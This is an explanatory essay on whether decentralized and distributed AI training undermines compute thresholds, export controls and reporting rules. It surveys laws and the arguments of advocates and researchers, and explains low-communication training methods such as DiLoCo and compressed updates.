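# Does decentralized training make compute regulation pointless?

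## Compute regulation and the concentration it relies on

Several governments regulate advanced AI partly through computing power. Some laws apply to a model once its training uses more than a set amount of computation, and the United States restricts who may buy the most capable chips. Some open-source advocates, builders of decentralized AI and critics of regulation argue that such rules cannot last, because developers can train large models on hardware spread over many places. Governance researchers mostly answer that such training stays too small or too visible to undermine the rules, or that it is a reason to regulate earlier and at other points.

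### Training, FLOP and clusters

The AI models at issue are very large sets of numbers called parameters. To train a model, a developer repeatedly runs text or other data through it, measures how wrong its predictions are, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Pre-training, the long first stage, gives the model its general knowledge. Later stages such as fine-tuning adapt it to particular uses. Running the finished model for users is called inference.

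Compute is processing power, and its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, likens the total FLOP of a training run to the distance a car has travelled. In this analogy, a chip's performance, measured in FLOP per second, is the car's speed. People easily confuse the two measures, and regulators have used both.

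Analysts often state computing power in H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia AI chip that performs roughly 10^15 operations a second. A cluster of 20,000 H100s running at full speed would need about two months to reach 10^26 FLOP. Real training runs would take longer because they run well below full speed.

A cluster is a group of chips wired together to work as one machine. In a common arrangement, each group of chips holds its own copy of the model and processes its own share of the data, and the copies then combine their updates so that they remain one model. This exchange has traditionally needed very fast links, which is the main technical reason for putting the chips in one very large building. Low-communication methods reduce the need for fast links, though by how much is a separate question. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the power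 demand of the largest runs at well above 100 megawatts, enough for around 80,000 households.

Regulators care about the FLOP total because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, but the relation is loose. A model's average error falls quite smoothly as compute increases, while its practical abilities improve much less predictably. Better algorithms also keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires. The Institute for Law & AI article cites research finding that algorithmic progress was equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months. The loose relation would be a problem even if all the world's chips were in one place, so it is separate from the argument about dispersal.

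### Why compute looked governable

Nineteen researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes made the fullest case for regulating AI through compute in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, February 2024). They argued that four properties make compute easier to govern than data, algorithms or skilled people, the other things a developer needs.

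**Compute is detectable.** A large training run takes tens of thousands of chips, housed in a facility that can cover several football fields and needs permits, cooling and a large power supply. Sastry and colleagues calculated that a 20,000-chip cluster announced by Amazon would draw more than 25 megawatts before counting storage, networking or cooling. They also noted that an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and that finding a data centre does not reveal what is running in it.

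**Compute is excludable.** Only one party can use a chip's capacity at a time, and whoever holds the chip can cut everyone else off, for example by unplugging it. Nobody can cut off access to a published algorithm in this way. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed.

**It is quantifiable.** Officials can count chips, and each chip has a measurable speed, memory and connection bandwidth. Nothing comparable exists for talent. Measuring a particular training run is harder than counting chips, though. The EU Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* describes two methods. One works from the hardware: number of chips, speed, running time. The other works from the model, and the usual rule of thumb is

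training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where a token is a word or a piece of one. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens comes to about 9 × 10^24. Both methods need facts that the developer holds. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the EU, US and UK approaches and found that all of them relied on self-reported figures, with no independent technical check (meters built into the chips could supply one, but they have yet to get past the research stage).

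**The supply chain for compute is concentrated.** The figures from Sastry and colleagues are several years old, but they illustrate this. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips in 2020. One Dutch company, ASML, made the lithography machines TSMC depended on. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, and three American firms dominated cloud computing outside China.

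Sastry and colleagues expected regulators to target both training and harmful use, but thought that rules on use would fail against the worst risks. Finished models can spread through publication or theft, and a single copy runs on relatively few chips, whereas training needs enough hardware for regulators to find. Sastry and colleagues also wanted regulators to leave small-scale computing alone, to limit the harm that compute rules could do, for example to privacy.

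They anticipated the dispersal objection, conceding in a footnote that decentralized training across many data centres, or on lower-quality hardware, might undermine detectability. Detectability does depend on chips being housed together, because inspectors and satellites can find the building and its power line. But excludability and the concentration of chipmaking do not depend on this in the same way, since a chip in a spare room may have come from the same factory as one in a data centre. Kryś and colleagues likewise expect compute to remain important, because low-communication training changes how developers can use it but does not reduce how much they need. The exception would be if ordinary gaming chips were good enough, because nobody restricts those very tightly.

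### Thresholds, export controls and reporting rules

Governments have based three kinds of rule on these properties. One is the compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting incidents. It relies on compute being quantifiable. The Institute for Law & AI article treats a threshold as a filter that picks out models for closer scrutiny, not as a measure of how dangerous they are.

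Export controls rely on excludability and on the small number of suppliers. In October 2022 the United States barred sales to Chinese organizations of the chips most relevant to AI, along with advanced chipmaking equipment, and it updated the rules a year later. The rules included exceptions for consumer hardware such as gaming chips. Since November 2026 a further US rule has covered some remote use of chips in data centres abroad. Export controls apply regardless of what the buyer intends to train, so enforcing them doesn't require calculating a training run's total FLOP.

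The remaining kind of rule requires hardware owners to tell the government about their hardware or their customers. Know-your-customer rules, borrowed from banking, require cloud providers to verify who is renting their chips. Ansari thinks this is straightforward for a single provider but hard across several, because a customer that one provider turns away can split the work among others.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also required owners to report large clusters, and cloud providers to report foreign customers running very large jobs. A cluster was reportable only if it exceeded 10^20 operations per second, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second,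 and sat in a single data centre. A cluster running at that speed would pass 10^26 operations in under twelve days. A company that divided a cluster of that size equally among three distant sites would have had no cluster to report, but it would still have had to report any model above the training threshold.

### The thresholds in December 2026

The EU AI Act has the lowest of the main thresholds. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and is therefore classed as posing systemic risk, when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, and it can change the threshold. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* marks no changes to this article from the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act.

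According to the Institute for Law & AI article, the EU's cumulative total includes pre-training, fine-tuning and even the generation of synthetic training data. The total doesn't depend on where the operations took place, so a run split over ten sites counts as much as the same run at one site.

The EU also has a lower threshold, which small dispersed runs are more likely to reach. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), Commission guidelines treat a model as general-purpose AI, which carries lighter duties, if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, images or video. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

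California's SB 53, the first state law of its type, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The law defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a broadly trained model that others can adapt to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 operations. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* gives the same 10^26 threshold and a starting date of 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a frontier law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

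In both California and New York, compute is only part of the test. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains that New York replaced its compute-based definition of that group with California's, which requires more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding year. A volunteer network that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and earned nothing would therefore escape the upper tier in both states, however capable the model was. California's legislators acknowledged part of this gap in their findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), which state that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

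Congress has not passed a threshold of its own. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals as they stood on 4 December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

- The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, described the original July version as covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a figure that officials could adjust by rule. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill.
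- The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require developers to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre limit "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is the obvious candidate.

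None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so the state thresholds would probably survive whichever one passed. All three also depend on a developer that the government can find and give orders to.

### Distributed and decentralized training

Whether there is such a developer depends on the kind of dispersed training. Many writers use "distributed" and "decentralized" as synonyms, but Kryś and colleagues separate them by how many sites a run uses and how many parties supply the hardware. Conventional training has one party at one site, which is how Elon Musk's company xAI trained Grok 3. *Distributed training* has many sites but a single party in charge. Their example is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained across several data centres. *Decentralized training* has many sites and many independent contributors. Their example is INTELLECT-1, a model with about 10 billion parameters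 that the startup Prime Intellect trained over ordinary internet connections, on chips on different continents. "Dispersed training" covers both, and a node is one self-contained group of chips taking part in such a run.

Large companies and decentralized projects differ in motive as well as layout. The companies spread training across sites because a single site can no longer easily get enough electricity. The decentralized projects want to pool enough hardware to build collectively owned models and to offset the dominance of those companies.

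Distributed training makes little difference to a law that applies above a compute threshold. OpenAI has lawyers and revenue and knows how much compute it used across all its sites, so a regulator can demand the total. The regulator does lose some of the physical evidence for checking that total, because several medium-sized facilities stand out less than one enormous one.

Decentralized training could leave no company to regulate. In the fully developed form that Kryś and colleagues describe, new nodes would join without permission, other nodes would verify their work through cryptographic proofs, and copies of the model would synchronize directly with each other instead of through a master server. If a node failed or its owner withdrew, the network would reorganize and continue training. Nobody would clearly be the "developer" who must file a safety plan, and it is unclear who would receive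 an order to halt the run. People in the decentralized AI community call this the "no off-switch" problem, and as of mid-2025 they had no clear solution.

Kryś and colleagues found no training protocol that had yet become fully decentralized, though that was a stated goal. A run can be centralized in its algorithm, when one server merges the updates, or in its operation, when one organization assigns the work and monitors the nodes. INTELLECT-1 used hardware from many contributors, but the startup Prime Intellect, which had about $20 million in venture funding, was behind it, so there was a company that a regulator could contact.

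## The argument step by step, and who makes it

A later network might have no company behind it, and some critics of compute rules have drawn a general conclusion from that possibility, mostly without spelling out the steps. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. Developers can train models above the regulated level on dispersed hardware, over ordinary internet connections.
2. People outside a regulator's reach can gather enough of this hardware.
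3. Regulators cannot detect these people, or cannot stop them.
4. A rule that its targets can escape achieves nothing.

Therefore, compute thresholds and export controls are pointless.

Steps 1 to 3 are factual claims, and the evidence on them is mixed. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* reports that low-communication methods can reduce the strain on network links about a hundredfold, which supports the claim about ordinary connections. But Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argues that the data centres for a very large run would be too big to keep secret even if a developer split up the run.

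Step 4 is a claim about what rules are for, so no training experiment could settle it. The factual steps establish at most that *some* developers can escape. For regulation to be pointless, either nearly all of them must escape, or a few escapes must be enough to defeat the rule.

### Dean Ball on thresholds

The policy writer Dean Ball gave a careful version of the argument in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (2024), an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. Ball uses "decentralized training" mostly to mean one developer spreading a training run over several data centres, which Kryś and colleagues would call distributed training. He thinks this makes compute thresholds brittle, because there are many ways to divide up 10^26 operations.

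Ball's main example is know-your-customer rules. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required data centres to check a customer's identity only if the customer used enough compute to train a covered model. The limit was sensible because checking every customer would be a huge burden. But Ball points out that evaders can also learn from it exactly how to avoid the check. They can divide a training run into pieces, perhaps as few as three or four, and run each at a different facility, below the limit. Governance researchers call this compute structuring.

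The trick works against limits set for each facility separately. Limiting each customer's total compute would require providers to pool their records, and Transformer suggests a government programme for this.

Ball is much less confident that AI training could come to resemble Folding@home, a project in which millions of people lent spare capacity on their own devices to simulate how proteins fold. He calls this more dramatic scenario unlikely, and said so again to a reader in the comments on Hyperdimensional. He also notes that nobody knew in 2024 whether a training run could span data centres owned by different companies, how many sites it could use, how far apart they could be, or whether it could mix different types of chip.

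He expects progress anyway because almost everyone in AI research would benefit from it. It would help large companies, which are short of electricity, and universities, which typically have a few hundred GPUs each (graphics processors, the usual chips for AI) and could combine them. It would also help Chinese developers, who want to get more out of limited hardware because of US export controls.

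Ball makes only part of the full argument. He treats splitting a training run as plausible but leaves open how far it can go, and he says he isn't very worried about OpenAI or the other leading companies hiding their compute. He concludes that compute thresholds are fine as a temporary way to get a few large companies to talk to the government about safety, but probably ineffective as the basis for lasting regulation. He mentions export controls only as a reason for Chinese interest in decentralized training, and does not conclude that they are pointless.

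### Builders and investors

People with a financial interest in decentralized training make much bolder claims about the hardware. Alexander Long works at Pluralis Research, a company developing decentralized training. In *Decentralized Training Looms* (2024), he argued that there was no core technical obstacle to training large models on consumer machines over the internet, and that a network could assemble far more computing power than any single company.

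Long's evidence for the latter is Bitcoin mining, which drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022. The 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 would draw about 0.24 gigawatts at full load, roughly a seventieth as much. Volunteers have never come close to this scale. Folding@home peaked in March 2020 at less than a hundredth of the computing power of Meta's planned chips. He concludes that a network has to pay its contributors.

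Long compares watts because Bitcoin mining involves no floating-point operations, which also weakens the comparison. Bitcoin shows that payment can attract machines and electricity on an enormous scale, but mining hardware can't train a model, so contributors would need to buy suitable chips.

A few months later, Long's *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) described how contributors might be paid with part ownership of the model, in proportion to the compute they supplied. Long acknowledged that no existing system had all the required technical properties, such as the ability to tolerate saboteurs while training a model too large for any one machine.

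The paper also explains why the "no off-switch" problem is hard to solve. A decentralized model would keep running as long as enough of the network stayed online to hold it. To stop it, the contributors would all have to withdraw at about the same time, while the model was earning them money. Long treats this as the most serious long-term risk of his proposal.

He does say that outsiders could halt a training run by repeatedly joining the network and submitting bad updates until the run failed. This could work if the network only spot-checks contributions and confiscates a deposit from anyone it catches, because a government could afford to lose the deposits. If the network could verify every contribution with little computation, the only option left might be physical interference, such as cutting communication lines.

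Long nevertheless thinks decentralization would reduce risk overall, because the data and methods would be public and changes to the model would need collective agreement. He also objects that countries with large AI companies currently set rules for users elsewhere, who never chose them. He does not argue in either paper that compute rules are pointless. Pluralis's stated goal is an "open, uncensored, decentralized, publicly owned" competitor to the large AI companies.

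Nous Research, which publishes open models, had a similar motive for developing DisTrO, its low-communication training method. Jeffrey Quesnelle of Nous said in a podcast, *DisTrO and the Quest for Community-Trained AI Models* (Peng, Quesnelle and Midha, 2024), that the team was afraid Meta would stop releasing its Llama models. Nous did not have 20,000 H100s, but it had a community of people willing to lend their GPUs. Quesnelle was worried about losing access to good open models, not trying to evade regulation.

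Nous Research's *Open Source AI Ethics* is closer to the futility argument. It describes distributed training as a "prudent counterbalance" to the abuse of power by companies and governments, and it argues that rules only work on people who obey them, which bad actors don't. This is step 4 without the other steps. On its own, it would also imply that laws against theft and fraud are pointless, since criminals ignore those too.

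Toth and Oprisa (2026) of Spheroid Labs make the most direct challenge to the case for compute governance. In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, they cite Sastry and colleagues' four properties of compute and write that a decentralized training protocol "attacks this bottleneck directly". Their method divides a model into blocks that separate machines can train independently, so no machine needs enough memory for the whole model. They argue that if this works at scale, networks of small participants could train capable models without a large cluster.

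Their experiments are a long way from that. The larger of their two training runs over the public internet used three machines, all with data-centre chips. They also report running a 75.8-billion-parameter model across several sites, but it had random weights and was not trained, because the test measured speed and memory.

Jake Brukhman is the founder and chief executive of CoinFund, which holds investments in decentralized AI companies, according to a note under his article. In *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race*, Brukhman (2026) presents decentralized networks as a third competitor, catching up faster than either the United States or China. He argues that rivals can outspend a data centre and governments can sanction or seize one, but nobody can do any of these things to a network. This is the most confident version of step 3. It isn't entirely independent of Long's version,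 since Long thanked Brukhman for comments on a draft of the July 2024 essay.

These interests affect which claims get attention, though they don't make the claims false. A builder gains when investors believe that dispersed training works and can grow very large. The builder gains much less if they believe that regulation is futile, because a network could be a good investment even if every compute threshold worked perfectly on OpenAI.

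Jack Clark has a different interest because he co-founded Anthropic, one of the large developers that thresholds are meant to cover. In *Import AI 409*, Clark (2025) discussed INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that Prime Intellect had begun training with 18 contributors in America, Australia and northern Europe. He wrote that much AI policy assumes a very small number of organizations will each amass huge amounts of compute. He said that if models like INTELLECT-2 turned out to be good and made money, loose federations pooling their hardware could become a new type of player. Clark accepts that the assumption behind the rules is vulnerable, but he does not say that the rules are futile.

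### Objections that do not depend on dispersal

Several well-known opponents of compute limits have other reasons for their position. Guillaume Verdon, who posts as "Beff Jezos" and runs the chip company Extropic, is a leader of effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible. According to Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024), he wants artificial general intelligence to arrive quickly and to stay beyond the control of any single corporation or government.

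That is a goal, and pursuing it would make little sense if control were already impossible. Verdon's reported objection to regulation is about timing. In a debate with the AI safety advocate Connor Leahy, quoted in the LessWrong post *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, he agreed that policy work should happen but thought it was "far too early".

Another accelerationist text, *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized*, rejects the futility argument outright. The article, published in the newsletter From the New World, responds to Sastry and colleagues and agrees with them that hardware is the easiest part of AI to restrict. It even calls a neutral compute cap the best compromise in theory, because a FLOP count can apply equally to every company, whereas a licensing agency would probably favour the established ones.

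The article opposes such rules in practice because states that require something to be registered usually go on to demand control of it, and because interest groups would shape the policy to serve themselves. Both objections assume that compute rules would have considerable force, so someone who holds them should be less worried if decentralized training makes the rules easy to evade.

The AI researcher François Chollet also used the word "pointless" in 2023, but for a reason other than dispersal. In a passage quoted on Simon Willison's blog, he compared compute caps to limits on the number of transistors in electronics. He thought regulators should deal with reckless applications and monopolies, and that the technology itself needed no regulation.

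In the essay where he discusses splitting runs, Ball separately objects that compute is only loosely related to capability. He says compute keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed threshold gradually catches startups, but raising it lets capable smaller models through. Within 18 months of GPT-4's release in March 2023, models with only 8 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4 on key benchmarks. OpenAI's o1 models complicated matters further because they performed better when given more time to reason after training.

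A developer who can reach a dangerous capability with far less compute than the threshold doesn't need to decentralize training to evade the rule. If the threshold is low enough to cover dangerous training, however, better algorithms help evaders by reducing the amount of hardware they need to network together.

Opponents also argue that nobody can recall a model after release. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the trained parameters), anyone with a copy can share it and remove its safeguards through further training. *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) considers whether governments could implement a ban on open-weight models. That question arises after training and is the same whether the developer trained the model in one building or many.

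Decentralized training doesn't require open weights. In Long's proposed network, no participant or group could extract a usable copy of the model without using more compute than it would take to train a new one. Long needs this because contributors' shares would be worthless if anyone could copy the model and run it more cheaply elsewhere. A regulator would find such a model hard to switch off, but if the design worked, it would also be hard to steal or strip of its safeguards.

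### Futility and perversity

In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished several standard arguments against reform. One is *futility*, the claim that a reform will make no difference. Another is *perversity*, the claim that it will worsen the problem it is meant to solve. Hirschman noticed that people often use both against the same policy. The two are hard to reconcile, because futility implies that the world is very hard to change and perversity implies that a reform can easily change it in the wrong direction.

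Ball's essay makes both arguments. His point about know-your-customer limits is a futility argument, because the evader splits the run and carries on as before. His comparison with the War on Drugs is a perversity argument. Ball thinks policymakers should assume by default that they do not control AI. He warns that if they act as though they do, they may drive much of its development "into the dark". They would then have less control than if they had left it alone.

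The futility and perversity arguments can both be right if they concern different developers. Some might be beyond the reach of any law, while others might work openly if there were no rule but go underground because of one. Evidence for futility would show that a rule left the amount and timing of advanced training unchanged, while evidence for perversity would show that it caused developers to move from visible places to hidden ones. Ball offers the drug war as an analogy but gives no examples of such a move in AI.

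The analogy to illegal drugs seems weak for frontier training. Many small producers can make drugs from cheap, widely available ingredients, while frontier training takes thousands of specialized chips from a handful of suppliers. The analogy fits released weights better, because copying them costs almost nothing.

A confrontation in June 2026 shows how a perverse effect might begin. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both offline that day, according to an Associated Press report on ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick justified the order in his letter by saying that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Reuters in the Miami Herald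 (2026).

*Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) described the order as an unprecedented use of export control law. Ball, by then a former White House official, said users should expect to have to prove their citizenship (The Express Tribune, *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*). The administration lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

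The cryptocurrency site Live Bitcoin News reports, in *CoinFund Founder Warns of AI Centralization, Backs Decentralized Models*, that Brukhman took the order as proof that AI was becoming dangerously centralized and called for decentralized networks as the only viable counterweight. A perversity argument needs this mechanism, in which a government's use of its power over a central provider makes a system without one more attractive.

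This is weak evidence, though. The order restricted who could use finished models, not the compute used to train them, so it didn't test thresholds or chip controls. Brukhman had already invested in decentralized AI, and his call for new networks doesn't show that any developer moved to one. According to a report on the site of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, he also conceded that algorithms were the obstacle to decentralized frontier training, although enough ordinary GPUs existed. The order also took effect within hours, because one company controlled access to the models.

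Phenomenal World (2025) makes a separate perversity argument against export controls, claiming that the Biden-era chip restrictions were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. On this view, the restrictions do harm by giving Chinese developers a reason to find substitutes and use their chips better, and dispersed training is only one way they might do that.

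### Whether a leaky rule achieves anything

Very few rules are impossible to evade, so step 4 can't be right as a general principle. Whether it is right about compute depends on the rule's purpose. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* lists three ways governments can use compute: seeing what developers are doing, shaping who gets computing power, and enforcing rules. How much evasion matters depends on whether the rule aims at transparency, delay or prohibition.

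Suppose a transparency law requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents once they use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. If a volunteer network passes that threshold and reports nothing, the government doesn't learn about that network, but it still gets everything that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have to report. The amount of information lost is roughly proportional to the share of important models that escape the law, and large companies currently train nearly all frontier models.

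Those companies also have little reason to hide. Their customers, investors and staff would notice, and writing a safety plan is probably much cheaper than redesigning a training run to conceal it. The groups most likely to evade the law are those it would otherwise burden heavily and those that want to do something illegal anyway. A transparency rule would therefore miss some of the developers a government most wants to know about. That is a real defect, but the rule would still be worth having for the others. Ball concedes much the same point about getting the largest companies to talk to the government.

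**Delay.** A rule can also aim to make advanced training slower and more expensive for certain people. US export controls on chips are the main example, though people certainly get around them. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the compute researcher Lennart Heim pointed to numerous reports of smuggling and noted that a company can use chips in another country remotely.

Even so, Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* finds that limited access to compute constrains Chinese AI companies, especially startups, and attributes this partly to export controls and partly to a shortage of capital. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. It is hard to say how much of the gap would remain without the controls. The constraint is also compatible with Phenomenal World's claim about innovation, because a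 shortage of chips can lead a company to get better at using them.

The value of a delay depends on what people do with it. A reader who replied to Ball on Hyperdimensional argued that dangerous abilities will probably spread eventually, and that governments should restrict them to a few people or organizations for as long as possible, to give others time to prepare, for instance by improving cybersecurity. By this argument, a rule that delays a dispersed project by two years is useful even if the project eventually succeeds. The rule would fail if dispersed training became so cheap that the delay shrank to a few weeks, or if nobody used the time to prepare.

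The same reader took the threat from decentralized training more seriously than Ball did. If a company refuses safety tests, the government would do much better to shut off its data centre than to imprison its employees, and chips have no rights to violate. Other methods of enforcement are harsher or less certain. This reader thinks losing compute rules to dispersed training would be serious because the rules are so useful, which assumes that they achieve something.

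**Prohibition.** Step 4 is most plausible when the aim is that *nobody* should train or release a certain kind of model. Here one escape may be enough. Imagine that 20 groups are each able to train a forbidden model and that each has a 5% chance of evading the ban. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

So a ban that stops each of the 20 groups 95% of the time would still fail nearly two times in three, because at least one group would get through. A transparency rule with the same evasion rate would, on average, get reports from 19 of the 20, which most people would call a success.

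The numbers are invented, and the conclusion could change with the number of capable groups and the harm one model can do. The number of groups depends on how much hardware people outside the regulator's reach can gather. With two groups instead of 20, the chance of an escape falls to about 10%. If a single user could build a biological weapon with the model, one escaped copy would be enough to defeat the ban's purpose. An escape would still be bad, but the ban would keep some of its value, if an attacker needed to run thousands of copies or if defenders had stronger models and time to prepare.

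The futility argument is therefore weakest against the thresholds already in force. The laws in the EU, California and New York impose duties on training above a certain amount of compute, but none of them bans it. The argument is stronger against some of the proposals in Congress. The MONITOR Act would require approval, for example, but a single group could release a model without it, and the weights might then be impossible to recall.

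## Whether large models can be trained over ordinary internet connections

Dispersing its hardware lets a group escape such a rule only if training over the internet works. This is step 1 of the futility argument, and it has more experimental evidence than the other steps. The main obstacle is the amount of data the machines have to exchange.

### Why ordinary training needs fast links

Most large training runs use data parallelism, in which groups of chips each train their own copy of the model. In each training step, every group computes a gradient from its part of the current batch of training data. The gradient is a list of numbers, one for each of the model's parameters, showing how to adjust that parameter to reduce the error. The groups then average their gradients and all make the same adjustment, which keeps their copies identical. A large run can have hundreds of thousands of these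 steps.

Epoch AI calculated what this would mean over a typical home connection, which uploads about 60 megabits per second (Mbps). Its example is a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters and which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. With batches of 63 million tokens, that makes about 235,000 steps. If each number takes up 32 bits, and a node has to send one full set and receive another, each step needs

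2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 Mbps ≈ 8 days

of communication. The whole run would take about 5,000 years.

Charles, Teston and colleagues at Google reached a similar conclusion in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) by estimating how fast the links would have to be. They simulated training a model of the same size on nodes powerful enough to compute a step in 20 seconds. With ordinary data parallelism, the nodes would need links of about 324 gigabits per second to spend even half their time computing, which is more than 5,000 times the speed of the home connection.

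### DiLoCo

Most dispersed training today builds on DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed at Google DeepMind. The idea is to let the copies of the model drift apart for a while and reconcile them only occasionally:

1. Every node starts with the same model and its own share of the training data.
2. Each node trains its copy alone for H steps, where H might be 30 or 500.
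3. Each node compares its parameters with the ones it started from. The difference is the total change that it made over the H steps.
4. The nodes average these changes. With M nodes, a shared starting model θ and a new copy θₘ at each node, the average is Δ = (1/M) Σ (θ − θₘ).
5. A second, "outer" optimizer uses Δ to update the shared model. Every node downloads the result and goes back to step 2.

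Douillard and colleagues got better results when the outer optimizer used Nesterov momentum than when it adopted the average of the copies. Momentum keeps some of the direction of earlier rounds, so a single noisy round has less influence.

The nodes now communicate once every H steps, so total traffic falls by a factor of H. But this isn't mathematically the same as ordinary training, and the only way to find out how much the drift matters is to try it. Douillard and colleagues mainly tested a 150-million-parameter model on eight nodes that synchronized every 500 steps. It reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same data and compute, so the drift did no harm in this case. But perplexity was 2.9% higher when the nodes synchronized every 1,000 steps than when they synchronized every 50.

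Increasing the number of nodes from 8 to 64 used eight times as much compute and data but only lowered perplexity from 15.02 to 14.96. The model was small and may have had little left to learn from extra data, so the result doesn't show how a large one would respond.

### Compressing the updates

Nodes can also send less data each time they synchronize. The simplest way is quantization, which means storing each number less precisely. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes using 8 bits per number instead of 32, which cuts the data to a quarter. Because the nodes also synchronized only every 100 steps, INTELLECT-1 needed about 400 times less communication than ordinary training.

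*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) went much further by not sending most of the numbers. Its method, SparseLoCo, divides an update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and keeps only the 64 largest in each block. It stores each of these in 2 bits and uses another 12 bits to record its position. This shrinks each block about 146-fold, from 131,072 bits to 896.

Throwing away 98% of an update sounds as if it should ruin the model. It doesn't, because of a technique called error feedback. Each node keeps a record of what it has left out, and adds this to its next update before choosing what to send:

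sent = compress(new change + 0.95 × leftover from earlier rounds)

Suppose a parameter needs to move by a small amount in the same direction every round. Its change is too small to send at first, but the leftover builds up until it is among the 64 largest in its block and is sent. The correction is delayed rather than lost, although the factor of 0.95 makes very old leftovers fade.

### What the savings add up to

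In Epoch AI's example, synchronizing every 500 steps would cut the 5,000 years of communication, which seemed to rule out training over the internet, to about 10 years. Also compressing each update 150-fold would cut that to about 25 days, which makes internet training seem easy.

The 25 days cover only communication, and the training itself would take more time. More importantly, nobody has shown that these two savings work together at this scale. Douillard and colleagues tested the 500-step interval on models of up to 400 million parameters, less than a thousandth the size of DeepSeek-V3. Lidin and colleagues used the 146-fold compression on a 72-billion-parameter model, but synchronized every 30 steps. With that compression and interval, communication in Epoch AI's example would take a little over a year. A 500 Mbps connection would cut this to under two months, so the result depends heavily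 on what counts as an ordinary connection.

Some evidence suggests that long intervals will work for large models. Charles and colleagues tried intervals of up to 300 steps and found that lengthening the interval did less damage as models grew, though they tested only fairly small models.

Nodes can also communicate while they train. In DiLoCo's basic form, all nodes stop training to exchange a full update. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025), a follow-up from the same group at Google, divides the model into fragments that synchronize at different times. A node sends one fragment, continues training, and receives the averaged version a few steps later. This lowers both the peak and total demand on the connection. If the 25 days of communication happened in the background of a run lasting several months, they might add almost nothing to its length.

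Even with streaming, a slow or broken node can hold up the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that removes this dependence. A central program merges whatever updates have arrived, gives more weight to nodes that have processed more data, and leaves out any that are offline. The method was tested in a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year, which meant more than one failure a minute. With eight independent groups, 88% of the computing time went to useful work, compared with 58% for an adaptable version of ordinary training. The resulting 5-billion-parameter models scored about the same.

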